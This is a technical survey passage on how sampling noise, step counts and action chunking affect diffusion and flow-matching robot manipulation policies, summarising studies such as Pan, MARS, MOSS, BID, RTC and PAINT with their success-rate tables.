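In *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising*, Clemente, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the initial noise at full size and scaled only the fresh noise. In their simulated tasks, a robot hand hammers a nail, moves a ball, turns a pen or opens a door. The table shows percentage success rates over 100 seeds per task. "Adapted" means they also changed which noise levels the sampler visits.

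| Sampler | Fresh-noise scale | Hammer | Ball | Pen | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 100 steps | 1 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 87 |
| DDPM, 100 steps | 0 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | none | 70 | 38 | 50 | 83 |
| DDPM, 5 steps | 1 | 91 | 91 | 85 | 100 |
| DDPM, 5 steps | 0 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 100 |
| DDPM, 2 steps, adapted | 1 | 87 | 64 | 74 | 97 |
| DDPM, 2 steps, adapted | 0 | 95 | 74 | 75 | 100 |
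| DDPM, 2 steps, adapted | 0.2 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 100 |
| Genetic denoising, 2 steps | 0.2 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 100 |

Removing the fresh noise from the 100-step sampler raised success on all four tasks, from an average of 78% to 97%. DDIM also adds no fresh noise, but it did much worse. It enlarges the deterministic noise term to compensate, while Clemente and colleagues left that term at its DDPM size, so their sample became cleaner than the schedule prescribes. They think DDIM's larger deterministic steps are unreliable early on, when the network's estimates are poor.

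They attribute much of the harm from noise to clipping, in which the sampler forces every coordinate of its estimate of the finished action into the allowed range from −1 to 1. Early estimates often hit these limits, which gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. Across their tests, scores tended to be lower when there was more clipping, and using less noise or fewer steps reduced clipping. The improvement may therefore come largely from fixing a fault in the sampler, in which case a policy that doesn't clip its estimates might gain less.

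With only two steps, a little noise worked better than none. Clemente and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Less noise keeps samples near the peak of a dominant mode, but combining little noise with few steps also biases samples toward modes near 0 and can miss better modes. They accept the loss of diversity because a robot can repeat one solution as long as it works.

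Genetic denoising is meant to recover some of the exploration by denoising several candidates at once. Before each step, it estimates how far each candidate is from the training distribution, using either the amount of clipping or the size of the predicted noise. It then randomly selects half of the candidates, favouring those that seem closer, and duplicates them to refill the group. This is more selective than lowering a temperature, because it tends to discard the samples that seem far away instead of pulling all of them inward. The gain over ordinary two-step sampling at the same noise scale was 6 points on the ball task and 2 or less on the others, differences that chance could explain with 100 seeds per task.

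### Large policies in 2026

Shrinking the initial noise can also cause errors in the network's output. The length of a Gaussian vector with N entries is almost always close to √N, with a typical relative variation of about 1/√(2N), or 1.8% for the 1,600 random numbers in a π0 draw. Halving the noise vector gives the network an input that almost never occurred in training, so its output may not follow the ideal flow at all.

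Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRN*, measured this in simulation by multiplying the noise of trained policies by factors from 0.02 to 2.3. Two of the policies were world-action models, which predict future video frames together with the actions:

- Cosmos3-Edge, which has 506,880 entries in its video noise, tolerated only factors between 0.95 and 1.05.
- DreamZero-14B kept its success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 and failed by 1.5.
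- Small diffusion policies from the Robomimic benchmark, with 28 noise entries, succeeded most often with noise smaller than normal.

Liu and colleagues counted a factor as tolerated if success was at most one standard error below normal, so the edges of these ranges may mark only a modest drop. For the two large models, the edges are also only approximate because each factor was tested in about 100 episodes. Even so, the difference between these two models suggests that a noise scale chosen for one policy can't safely be used for another.

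The number of sampling steps also changes the spread of the sampled actions. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a single Gaussian, coarse Euler steps leave the average action unchanged but shrink the variation around it. If the demonstrated actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 0.06 with ten steps, 0.01 with two and 0 with one. Taking fewer steps to save time can therefore act like lowering the temperature.

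Yang and colleagues compared ten steps with two for π0 on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of longer tasks. When the robot used a new chunk every 5 actions, two steps lowered success from 81.2% to 78.5%. When it used a new chunk every 20 actions, two steps raised success from 86.9% to 90.5%. They explain that varied draws help when the robot can correct them quickly, but cause drift when it follows one draw for a long time. Multiplying the initial noise by a constant did not reproduce the gain. It also distorted the average trajectory, which would not happen if π0 had learned a single Gaussian and sampled it ideally.

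The pattern was much weaker in the other two policies. π0.5 barely changed on the same tasks. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell by 5.5 points with frequent new chunks and by 1.8 points with longer execution when it went from four steps to two.

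## Whether different samples are different behaviours

Two samples from a policy may send the arm along the same route a few millimetres higher or lower, which is scatter around one movement, or along different routes, which means the samples come from different modes.

The overall spread of the samples can't tell these apart. If the arm passes an obstacle 20 cm to the left or 20 cm to the right, with 1 cm of scatter around each route, the standard deviation of its sideways position is about 20 cm. A single broad cluster centred on the obstacle can have the same standard deviation. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, therefore split the variation in demonstrated actions into two parts and calculate

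**r = B / (B + β·W + δ)**

B is the variance between the average actions of different modes, W is the variance within each mode, β is an adjustable weight and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. r is calculated from demonstrations of similar situations. With β = 1, r is 400/401, or nearly 1, for the two routes around the obstacle and 0 for the single broad cluster.

The distinction matters to someone standing near the arm. A few runs reveal ordinary scatter, and standing slightly farther away allows for it, but a rare mode can take many more runs to appear. If the arm goes left 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of going left ten times in a row, and someone who has watched those ten runs may decide that the right side is a safe place to stand. Ma and colleagues note that flow policies tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data, so demonstrations that favour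 one route by nine to one could easily produce such a policy.

### Looking for modes in standard benchmarks

Pan and colleagues tested whether policies trained on common benchmarks have separate modes. They first compared flow and regression policies on 28 simulated benchmarks, using the same networks for both. With the best network for each method, regression reached at least 95% of flow's success rate on all but a few tasks. The exceptions required precision, such as Tool-Hang, in which the arm has to insert one part into another. The two methods performed similarly on Push-T, the standard illustration of a choice between left and right.

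A regression policy can succeed without representing several modes, so this comparison doesn't reveal what the flow policies had learned. To find out, Pan and colleagues held the observation fixed and sampled many actions from a flow policy. They chose situations in which several actions seemed reasonable:

- In Push-T, the robot was on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equivalent.
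- In Kitchen, a simulated arm has to complete four jobs, such as opening a cabinet or turning a knob, and at the start it could begin with any of several.
- In Tool-Hang, the arm was about to make the insertion, a point at which the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time.

The samples formed a single cluster in all three cases, and in Push-T they all went to the same side. The Push-T result is easier to trust because the paths are visible. For Kitchen and Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues looked for clusters with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into a picture and can distort distances. They also estimated how well each sampled action would turn out by continuing to run the policy after it, and found that the best actions were spread evenly through the cluster.

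They then ran the policy with the noise set to zero, with ordinary random noise, and with the mean of the actions from 64 random draws. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Noise used | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 97 | 99 | 78 |
| Random noise | 97 | 99 | 80 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 95 | 97 | 76 |

If half the samples went left around an obstacle and half went right, their mean would lead into it. Using the mean action lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, so the policies' samples probably did not split strongly between different behaviours at moments that mattered for success.

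The zero-noise result is weaker evidence. In the two-action flow described earlier, the zero-noise sample ends midway between the routes only because both are equally common. If 70% of demonstrations had gone right, that sample would go safely to the right, even though the policy would still have two modes.

Even executing the mean action may not reveal a brief split between samples that pass an obstacle on different sides. An arm that heads straight for the obstacle during one chunk may drift slightly to one side. If the next observation favours that side, the arm still gets round.

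In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the training data. They used a flow policy with zero noise to record new Tool-Hang demonstrations, kept only the successful ones, and trained new policies on them. Averaged over three networks, flow's success rate fell from 0.78 on the human demonstrations to 0.72 on the new ones, while regression's rose from 0.58 to 0.64. They emphasise that flow still did better with a deterministic demonstrator, so multiple modes can't explain all of its advantage. But that advantage shrank from 20 points to 8, and they accept that the human data may contain some hidden multimodality. The new demonstrations also came from a network instead of people, so other differences in the data may have contributed to the change.

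### Variety that comes from the observation

In the Kitchen demonstrations, people did the four tasks in many different orders. Pan and colleagues ran each kind of policy 1,000 times and counted the orders it produced. Flow policies with random noise, flow policies with zero noise and regression policies all showed similar variety. Regression involves no random draw, so its variety must have come from differences in what the policy observed.

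Pan and colleagues attribute this to how thinly demonstrations cover the possible observations. Splitting each of an observation's d dimensions in two gives 2^d cells, or about a million when d is 20. The Kitchen dataset has 566 demonstrations. Two demonstrators therefore rarely face nearly the same observation, so the training data rarely contain conflicting actions for similar observations.

Suppose one demonstrator went left when the gripper was at 10.0 cm and another went right when it was at 10.2 cm. A network can fit both by learning to go left below 10.1 cm and right above it. The noise then has almost no influence on the route, but moving the gripper from 10.0 to 10.2 cm changes the route from left to right. If many demonstrators had gone each way from both positions, the network could not fit them with a threshold, and a flow policy would have to learn to go either way from the same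 position, depending on the noise.

Pan and colleagues measured how sharply policies respond to such differences. They picked 100 ambiguous states for each task and disturbed the demonstrated action slightly in 64 ways. After each disturbance, they ran the simulator for one step and divided the change in the policy's next prediction by the size of the disturbance. The table shows the largest ratio at each state, averaged over the states.

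| Task and type of observation | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

In Kitchen, a small disturbance could change the next prediction by more than ten times the disturbance's size, which fits a sharp switch. The Push-T policies' predictions changed much less, as expected if the policies had settled on one side. Comparisons between tasks are rough because the size of a prediction also depends on how many numbers it contains.

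Regression was at least as sensitive as flow on every task, so replacing a flow policy with a regression policy would not remove this source of variety. Pan and colleagues also prove that when the actions for each observation form a single cluster at least as concentrated as a Gaussian with variance 1/κ, an ideal flow policy's action is at most √(1 + 1/κ) times as sensitive to the observation as its velocity field is. For a standard deviation of 0.5, κ is 4 and the factor is only 1.12, so the repeated steps of flow sampling add little ability to switch sharply. This limit does not hold when the actions form two separate clusters, as the shifting boundary in the two-action flow showed.

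The Kitchen counts don't show how much of the flow policy's variety came from noise and how much from observations. A policy that picked an order at random on every run could produce the same totals as one whose order depended entirely on small differences in the starting state. Running the policy from each starting state several times, with different noise each time, would separate the two effects.

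On a physical robot, no two camera images are exactly alike. A change of route caused by the lighting could surprise a person nearby as much as one caused by a random number.

### A deterministic policy that performs as well

Pan and colleagues also built a policy that uses no random numbers at run time, the minimal iterative policy (MIP). It predicts an action in two passes through one network:

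**â₀ = π(o, 0, t = 0)**

**â = π(o, 0.9·â₀, t = 0.9)**

The first pass takes the observation o and a block of zeros and produces a rough action â₀. The second pass takes o and a scaled copy of â₀ and produces the final action â.

Noise appears only in training. The first pass learns to predict the demonstrated action a from the observation alone. The second pass learns to recover a from the mixture 0.9·a + 0.1·z, where z is Gaussian noise.

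Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 in several ways on the 130 tasks of LIBERO to compare MIP with flow on a large model. The table gives success rates in percent on four parts of the benchmark. LIBERO-10 is also called LIBERO-Long.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Flow, 10 steps | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
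| MIP, 2 passes | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

MIP and flow score about the same. Training regression with absolute instead of squared error made a bigger difference, lowering its LIBERO-10 score to 62.4.

Results for the smaller networks were similar overall, with some exceptions. On an image-based task called Square, one Transformer trained as MIP succeeded in 90% of episodes at its best checkpoint (a saved version of the network) but averaged 4% over its last five checkpoints. The same network trained as a flow policy averaged 93%.

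MIP's advantage over plain regression seems to come from combining training noise with a second pass. On Tool-Hang with one type of network, regression succeeded 46% of the time. Adding only a second pass lowered this to 33%, and adding only noise raised it to 54%. MIP, which has both, reached 74%, and nine-step flow reached 66%. Pan and colleagues think the noise teaches the second pass to correct an imperfect first guess. They also found that MIP and flow both stay closer to demonstrated actions in unfamiliar states, but they have no theory yet of why.

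Noise can therefore be useful during training even if the robot never samples any when choosing actions afterwards. Chi and colleagues' good results with diffusion policies are compatible with this.

### Tasks with several routes

Nobody in this dispute denies that flow policies can learn separate modes. Pan and colleagues illustrate a case in which demonstrators do two different things in the same state and a flow policy learns both, but they argue that common benchmarks rarely contain such data.

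The evidence conflicts most directly on Push-T. Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy went left or right about equally often from one position, whereas Pan and colleagues' flow policy always went to the same side from a symmetric position. The two policies came from different training runs and used different sampling methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Ma and colleagues provide clearer evidence that noise can select a route. In their 2D Navigation task, a simulated agent can reach its goal by four routes. They ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times, and it reached the goal in 939 runs. Of these, 188 used the lowest route, 242 the second lowest, 267 the third and 242 the highest.

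As in Kitchen, counts like these could reflect differences in the observations, so the test in which they changed the noise is more informative. The vertical part of the noise behind each run's first chunk had an average that rose steadily from −0.30 for the lowest route to 0.29 for the highest. They then ran the policy 100 times for each route, drawing new noise with the usual spread but centred on that route's average. This raised the lowest route's share from 20% to 62% when the noise was centred on its average, and the highest route's from 26% to 56% when it was centred on that route's average.

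The initial noise influenced the route but did not determine it. Ma and colleagues prove that an ideal flow divides the noise into one zone for each mode, as the two-action flow did. In a real policy, limited data, an imperfect network and a small number of sampling steps blur the boundaries between zones.

There is also some evidence from physical robots. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, a paper from the same laboratory, deliberately recorded equal numbers of demonstrations for two ways of doing each of four tasks:

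- picking up a mug by its rim or its handle (100 demonstrations of each)
- picking up a carrot or a daikon (100 of each)
- pushing a T-shaped block by an upper or a lower path (50 of each)
- pushing an orange or a purple block to its target (50 of each)

In the T-block task, the robot returned to the same starting pose before every demonstration. It first moved to a random point so that its previous motion would not indicate which path came next. This produces conflicting actions for nearly identical observations, which Pan and colleagues say are usually missing.

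Jia and colleagues measured how evenly a policy used the two modes with the score γ = 2·min(n₁, n₂)/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of successful runs in each mode. A score of 1 means the successful runs were split evenly, and 0 means they all used the same mode. Their new policy, MARS, scored slightly higher than ordinary flow matching on three of the four physical tasks.

But they ran each policy only 10 times on the mug and vegetable tasks and 20 times on the other two. A policy that chose between two modes by flipping a fair coin would average a γ of only about 0.75 over ten successful runs and 0.82 over twenty. Small differences in γ therefore mean very little, although it can still distinguish a policy that uses both modes from one that always uses the same mode.

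The same type of policy can also lose its modes. On the mug task, flow matching drifted towards a single grasp when Jia and colleagues trained it on 50 demonstrations instead of 200, or trained it for too long. They suggest that the network overfits to small differences in the robot's starting pose or the background, so it stops varying its behaviour when the starting conditions are the same. Their explanation is close to Pan and colleagues' account of sparse data. The two groups' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because whether noise produces different behaviours seems to depend heavily on how often the demonstrations conflict in nearly identical situations and how closely the network fits the demonstrations.

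### Adding noise where actions diverge

MARS stands for Modality-Adaptive Robot Sampling. Its design assumes that most of a task allows only one sensible movement and that a robot needs randomness mainly at junctions. It is a flow policy with a different starting point:

**a₀ = (1 − w) ⊙ h + w ⊙ ε**

Here h is the robot's recent measured actions, ε is Gaussian noise, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The vector w holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the action. A small network predicts w from the camera images and, optionally, the robot's joint readings. Sampling starts close to the recent motion when the weights are near 0, and from almost pure noise when they are near 1. The weights never reach exactly 0, so some noise always remains.

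Ordinary training would push w towards 0, because recent actions are usually closer to the next action than random noise is. Jia and colleagues therefore add a penalty that doesn't require anyone to label the modes by hand. For each training example, they find the 20 examples with the most similar recent motion and measure how much their next actions differ. The penalty applies when the starting points for sampling differ by less than that.

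This method compares past motion, not camera images. If two situations look different but come after similar movements, it may treat them as ambiguous and keep noise that the robot doesn't need.

The weight also sets the number of sampling steps, from one when w is small to ten when it is large. On the physical robots, this cut the time to compute an action from about 28 milliseconds for ordinary flow matching to about 5. Jia and colleagues report an 83.20% reduction in that time and a 16.67% improvement in average success rate. A deterministic policy that started from recent actions alone took about 3 milliseconds, but it used only one mode in each physical task and often got stuck near an obstacle in the simulated navigation task.

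Less noise also seems to help when there is only one sensible strategy. In a simulated cube-stacking task, after 100 passes through the training data, MARS succeeded in 98% of runs, the deterministic policy in 86% and flow matching in 58%. Flow matching was still improving at that point, so its lower success rate may partly reflect slower learning.

MARS should reduce scatter where all the demonstrators moved alike, which is the easier half of the problem for a bystander, but it deliberately keeps the choice between routes. MOSS lets the operator make that choice. Each mode has its own Gaussian noise source, and the operator requests a mode by selecting its source. In Ma and colleagues' tests on three physical tasks, the robot followed the request 84.2% of the time on average.

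### Which tasks the evidence covers

The results come from quite different kinds of task:

| Source | Tasks | How the demonstrations varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 28 simulated benchmarks for success rates; Push-T, Kitchen and Tool-Hang for the noise tests | Mostly whatever variety the standard datasets contained | One cluster of actions, even in ambiguous states |
| Chi and colleagues | Push-T, one illustrated position | Two possible routes around the block | Both routes, about equally often |
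| Jia and colleagues | 8 simulated and 4 physical tasks, of which 4 simulated and all 4 physical ones allow several strategies | Two strategies in equal numbers on each physical task | Modes survive with enough data, but can disappear with less data or overtraining |
| Ma and colleagues | 2D Navigation, for the test of ordinary flow | Four possible routes | All four routes, with the noise influencing which one |

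None of these tests shows how many modes large VLAs have in everyday use. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears in multi-task training and whether their conclusions hold for large-scale pretraining. On LIBERO, they found that a version of π0 without random draws can succeed about as often as the flow version, but they looked for clusters of actions only in the smaller single-task policies.

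Other researchers still treat multiple modes as a reason to keep sampling. *ESP* (2026), which proposes a way to generate varied actions in one step, argues that several behaviours can succeed for the same image and instruction. That is surely true of many household tasks, but a trained policy can use only one behaviour even when the task allows several, as Pan and colleagues found in Push-T.

Large training sets could make real modes more or less likely. They contain more near-repeats of the same situation, which favours real modes, but also more varied scenes and instructions, which spread the data across more situations. Sampling a large VLA many times from the same observation, at many points during ordinary tasks, would show which effect is stronger.

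## How action chunks spread one random draw over time

A policy that predicts 50 actions for a robot running at 50 actions per second plans one second of motion from each random draw. The number of predicted actions is the prediction length, H. The execution horizon, s, sets how much of that second the robot performs:

| Execution horizon | Motion from one draw | Draws in a 10-second task |
|---|---|---|
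| 50 | 1 second | 10 |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | 20 |
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | 100 |
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 500 |

The noise contains separate random numbers for each of the 50 actions, but the network denoises them together, so the actions normally form one coherent movement. If a draw sends the arm to the left of an obstacle and s is 25, the arm moves left for half a second before the next draw can change its direction.

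### What a longer horizon gains and costs

If someone moves a cup just after the camera takes a picture, a robot with a horizon of 25 keeps reaching for the old position for about half a second, plus the time needed to compute a new chunk. A shorter horizon reduces that lag but makes the robot draw a new random sample more often.

*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) explains why frequent switches between chunks can hurt performance. People follow plans that a single image doesn't reveal, such as which hand to use or how long to pause. Most policies receive only the last observation or two, so a new chunk may not continue the old plan. Within a chunk, each action can follow from the ones before it, so a longer chunk keeps to one plan for longer. However, its later actions rely on older information, which matters most when the surroundings are unpredictable.

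They tested this on a simulated line of 11 positions. The demonstrator moves forward one position at a time but pauses for several steps in the middle. A policy given only the current position has no record of how long it has waited. When every forward move worked, a horizon of 10 reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. When 40% of moves failed at random, a horizon of 1 did best. At 20%, the best horizon was 5.

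The same pattern appeared on Push-T with VQ-BeT, a policy that samples discrete action codes. Liu and colleagues disturbed the executed actions with random noise and measured success rates in percent:

| Size of disturbance | Each chunk run without replanning | New chunk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 29.5 |

Without disturbances, success fell by 15 points when the policy generated a new chunk at every step, even though this gave it more recent information. Drawing new random samples so often probably explains some of that loss.

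Spreading one random draw over time can't fully explain why chunks help, because they also help a policy that draws nothing at random when it runs. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which has a random input during training but sets it to zero at run time. Its average success over four simulated settings rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, or two seconds of motion. Chunks of 200 and 400 did slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up, and that chunks cope better with pauses in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues find the first reason unclear, since the robot can't correct an error until the chunk ends.

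Longer chunks are also harder to predict. *Diffusion Policy*'s linear example shows why, and *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025) gives the formula. If the demonstrator always applies the rule u = −Kx to the current state x, the correct action j steps into a chunk is

**u_{t+j} = −K(A − BK)^j x_t**

where A and B describe how the system moves by itself and how it responds to an action. The first action requires only the demonstrator's rule K. Every later one also requires a prediction of how the system will respond, and errors in that prediction can grow with j. This fits the remark in *When to Switch* (2026) that later actions in a longer chunk become unreliable without new observations.

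### When successive chunks disagree

Suppose a policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and each chunk makes that choice independently. The chance that five successive chunks agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. With a horizon of 25, those five chunks cover 2.5 seconds. With a horizon of 5, the policy needs 25 chunks to cover the same time, and the chance that they all agree is about 1 in 17 million.

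Real robots do much better than this, because moving left changes the next observation. Suppose the demonstrators' two routes move away from the centre at 4 cm per second, one to each side, with a scatter of 1 cm around each route. After half a second, an arm that went left is 2 cm left of centre. By Bayes' rule, a demonstrator at that position and point in the reach has a 99.97% chance of being on the left route, so an ideal policy almost always continues left.

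The benefit shrinks if the robot redraws sooner. After a tenth of a second, the arm is 0.4 cm from the centre, and the chance of continuing left is 58%. If the arm stays on the left route, that chance rises to 78%, 95% and 99% at the next three redraws. All five chunks therefore agree about 43% of the time, well above 1/16. Nearly all first changes of side happen while the two routes are less than 2 cm apart, so most of them cause hesitation at the start of the movement rather than a late swerve.

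This symmetry-breaking probably partly explains why Chi and colleagues' policy kept to one side of the T-shaped block within each rollout. If a policy has only one cluster of actions, as Pan and colleagues found on several benchmarks, successive chunks can't follow different routes. They can still differ by a few millimetres where they join, which may make the arm jerk.

### Computing while the arm moves

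The calculation above assumed that a new chunk was ready immediately. In practice, while the policy computes, the robot either stops (synchronous execution) or continues with the old chunk (asynchronous execution). Stopping slows the robot and makes the arm move differently than in the demonstrations, which contain no such pauses.

Asynchronous execution keeps the arm moving, but each new chunk is based on an old observation. The delay d is the number of control steps that pass while the policy computes a chunk. The first d actions are out of date when the chunk is ready, so the robot skips them and executes the next s, where s is the horizon. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with 12-action chunks, a horizon of 8 and a delay of 4, in which the robot skips four actions and executes the remaining eight. With 50-action chunks, a horizon of 25 and a delay of 6, the last action the robot executes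 from a chunk comes 0.6 seconds after the camera image used to compute it.

The delay depends heavily on the hardware. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) uses estimates for π0 that range from less than one control step on a data-centre processor to 13 steps over a slow cloud connection. The real figures may well be higher, since its estimate for a consumer RTX 4090 card is 31 milliseconds, while *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 milliseconds for action generation alone on the same card.

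Delay also undoes some of the symmetry-breaking. In the two-route example, a horizon of 25 steps can be combined with a delay of 16 steps, the longest delay that Black and colleagues tested on a robot. The second chunk then uses an observation from 0.18 seconds into the movement, when the arm was only 0.7 cm left of centre. The chance of switching to the right is 26%, compared with 0.03% without the delay. If the chunk does switch, the arm is 2 cm to the left by the time the chunk is ready, but the chunk would place it 2 cm to the right. A robot that simply starts executing the new chunk has to try to cover those 4 cm in a single control step.

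### Averaging the overlapping chunks

Zhao and colleagues smoothed ACT's movements with temporal ensembling. They ran the policy at every control step, so many chunks contained a prediction for the same moment, and the robot executed a weighted average of those predictions:

**a_t = Σ_i w_i · a_t^(i) / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(−m·i)**

Here a_t^(i) is the i-th prediction for time t, counting from the oldest (i = 0), and m sets how strongly the average favours old predictions. A smaller m lets new observations take effect sooner. If m is 0.01 and 100 chunks overlap, the newest prediction gets 37% of the oldest one's weight.

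In their tests, ensembling raised ACT's success by 3.3% and that of a simpler network by 4%, but it lowered the score of a method that retrieves actions directly from the demonstrations. They suggest that ensembling smooths out a network's prediction errors, which a method that copies recorded actions doesn't have. ACT makes no random draws at run time, so the gain is weak evidence of how averaging random samples would affect success.

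If a generative policy's old chunk passes an obstacle on the left and its new chunk passes it on the right, averaging them can send the arm into the obstacle, as squared-error regression did. A milder version occurs when the robot retries a failed grasp. *Start Right, Arrive Right* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that older chunks may continue forward while newer ones move back to correct the mistake, so the average leaves the arm in between.

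How often this matters depends on the task. Liu and colleagues averaged each new chunk of a diffusion policy with the previous one and got competitive results on several of seven simulated tasks but worse results on two. Black and colleagues tested temporal ensembling in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, on tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. Ensembling performed poorly even with no delay, which they attributed to averaging between modes. On a real two-armed robot with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, ensembling made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Either averaging between modes or using stale predictions in a feedback loop could have caused the oscillation.

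### Choosing the sample that fits

Bidirectional Decoding, or BID, draws many chunks and executes one that continues the previous plan, so it never has to average two routes. At each control step, Liu and colleagues draw 16 chunks and calculate how far each one departs from the chunk they chose one step earlier:

**L_B = Σ_j ρ^j · ‖a_{t+j}^new − a_{t+j}^old‖**

The sum covers the time steps that both chunks contain, and ρ gives less weight to later ones. Following the old plan too closely would make the robot ignore new information, so BID adds a second score. The second score favours chunks that resemble the policy's other samples and differ from samples of a weaker version of the policy, saved early in training. The robot follows the chunk with the best total score.

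Drawing more samples makes it likely that at least one continues along the robot's current route, even if each draw is independent. With two equally common routes, the chance is 99.998% for 16 samples. If the policy takes the current route only 10% of the time, the chance is still 81%.

Across seven simulated tasks, BID improved success by 32% in relative terms, and by 46% when Liu and colleagues also averaged successive chunks. Their baseline drew a new chunk at every control step, which should make inconsistency worst, so the gain could be smaller for a robot that executes half a chunk at a time. In the VQ-BeT test without disturbances, BID raised success with constant replanning from 48.9% to 54.4%, closing about a third of the gap to the 64.0% achieved without replanning.

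In 20 attempts per method on a real robot, BID picked up a cup that someone was pulling on a string twice as often as the other methods did. BID's main drawback is the extra computation. Black and colleagues found that drawing 16 samples from π0.5 took 2.3 times as long as running their own method.

### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking (RTC), a method from Black and colleagues, steers a single sample towards the old chunk while the flow is generating the sample. The idea comes from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. RTC treats the actions that the robot will execute during the delay as known and fills in the later ones.

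1. While the arm executes the current chunk, the computer takes a new observation and predicts the delay from recent delays, using the longest one to be safe.
2. It draws fresh Gaussian noise for the new chunk.
3. At each flow step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old chunk's remaining actions and corrects the velocity to reduce the difference.
4. As soon as the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it, skipping the actions whose time has passed.

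In the notation used earlier for flow matching, the estimate of the finished chunk is

**Â = x_t + (1 − t) · b_t(x_t | o)**

and the corrected velocity is

**b′ = b + g_t · Jᵀ W (Y − Â)**

Y is the old chunk, W holds a weight for each action, and J is the derivative of the estimate Â with respect to the partly finished chunk x_t. The factor g_t sets the strength of the correction. Black and colleagues cap g_t because the method otherwise became unstable with the few steps that robots use.

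The weights determine how closely the new chunk follows the old one. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the first 6 actions have a weight of 1, and the next 19 have weights that fall from 0.88 to almost 0. The last 25 have a weight of 0 because the old chunk has no actions for those steps. The robot then executes actions 7 to 31 of the new chunk, and the last 6 of these received no guidance. When Black and colleagues guided only the first d actions, a new chunk could still change strategy, particularly when d was small.

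They tested RTC with π0.5 on six real tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The comparison took 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. RTC completed tasks faster than stopping between chunks, even after they subtracted the pauses, which suggests it also made fewer mistakes. Adding up to 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow RTC, but it steadily slowed the robot that stopped between chunks. Each method had only ten trials per task at each delay, but RTC's advantage was statistically significant with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay.

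Agouzoul found that RTC was less robust in other settings. At long delays in Kinetix with 30-action chunks, it hardly improved on simply switching chunks. With SmolVLA on LIBERO, its success rate fell from about 75% with no delay to about 20% with a 20-step delay, while that of simple switching fell from about 61% to 10–12%. The LIBERO test may be unfair to RTC because it executed all 50 actions of each chunk. RTC as published limits execution to H − d actions, or 30 at a 20-step delay, so that the old and new chunks overlap.

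RTC also lengthens the delay it is meant to hide, because the correction requires a backward calculation through the network. In Agouzoul's test, this increased the time per chunk from 405 to about 470 milliseconds. A later version, training-time RTC, avoids this calculation by training the policy to continue from actions that are already fixed.

### Choosing the starting noise

PAINT, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, leaves the flow alone and changes the noise it starts from. It looks for initial noise that makes the new chunk begin with the actions the robot is already committed to. The procedure runs the flow three times:

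1. Draw fresh noise and turn it into a chunk in the usual way.
2. Replace the first d actions of that chunk with the committed ones, then run the flow backwards to find the noise that would produce the result.
3. Keep the first d rows of that noise, take the remaining rows from the original fresh noise, and run the flow forwards again to get the chunk that the robot will use.

The method relies on each row of noise mostly affecting the action in the same row. Ho and colleagues warn that this may fail when the actions form several distinct modes. For example, if the fresh noise would take the robot right around an obstacle but the committed actions go left, PAINT changes only the rows for the first few actions, and the rest of the chunk may still head right. In their real-robot tests, the delay was about 3 steps, so for π0 the method replaced 3 rows of noise and left the other 47 random.

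They compared PAINT with temporal ensembling and RTC on real robots, with 20 trials per method and task. The table shows success rates in percent for the three single-arm tasks:

| Policy | Task | Temporal ensembling | RTC | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Stack blocks | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Put toy in drawer | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Put banana in pot | 60 | 70 | 70 |
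| π0 | Stack blocks | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| π0 | Put toy in drawer | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| π0 | Put banana in pot | 10 | 55 | 55 |

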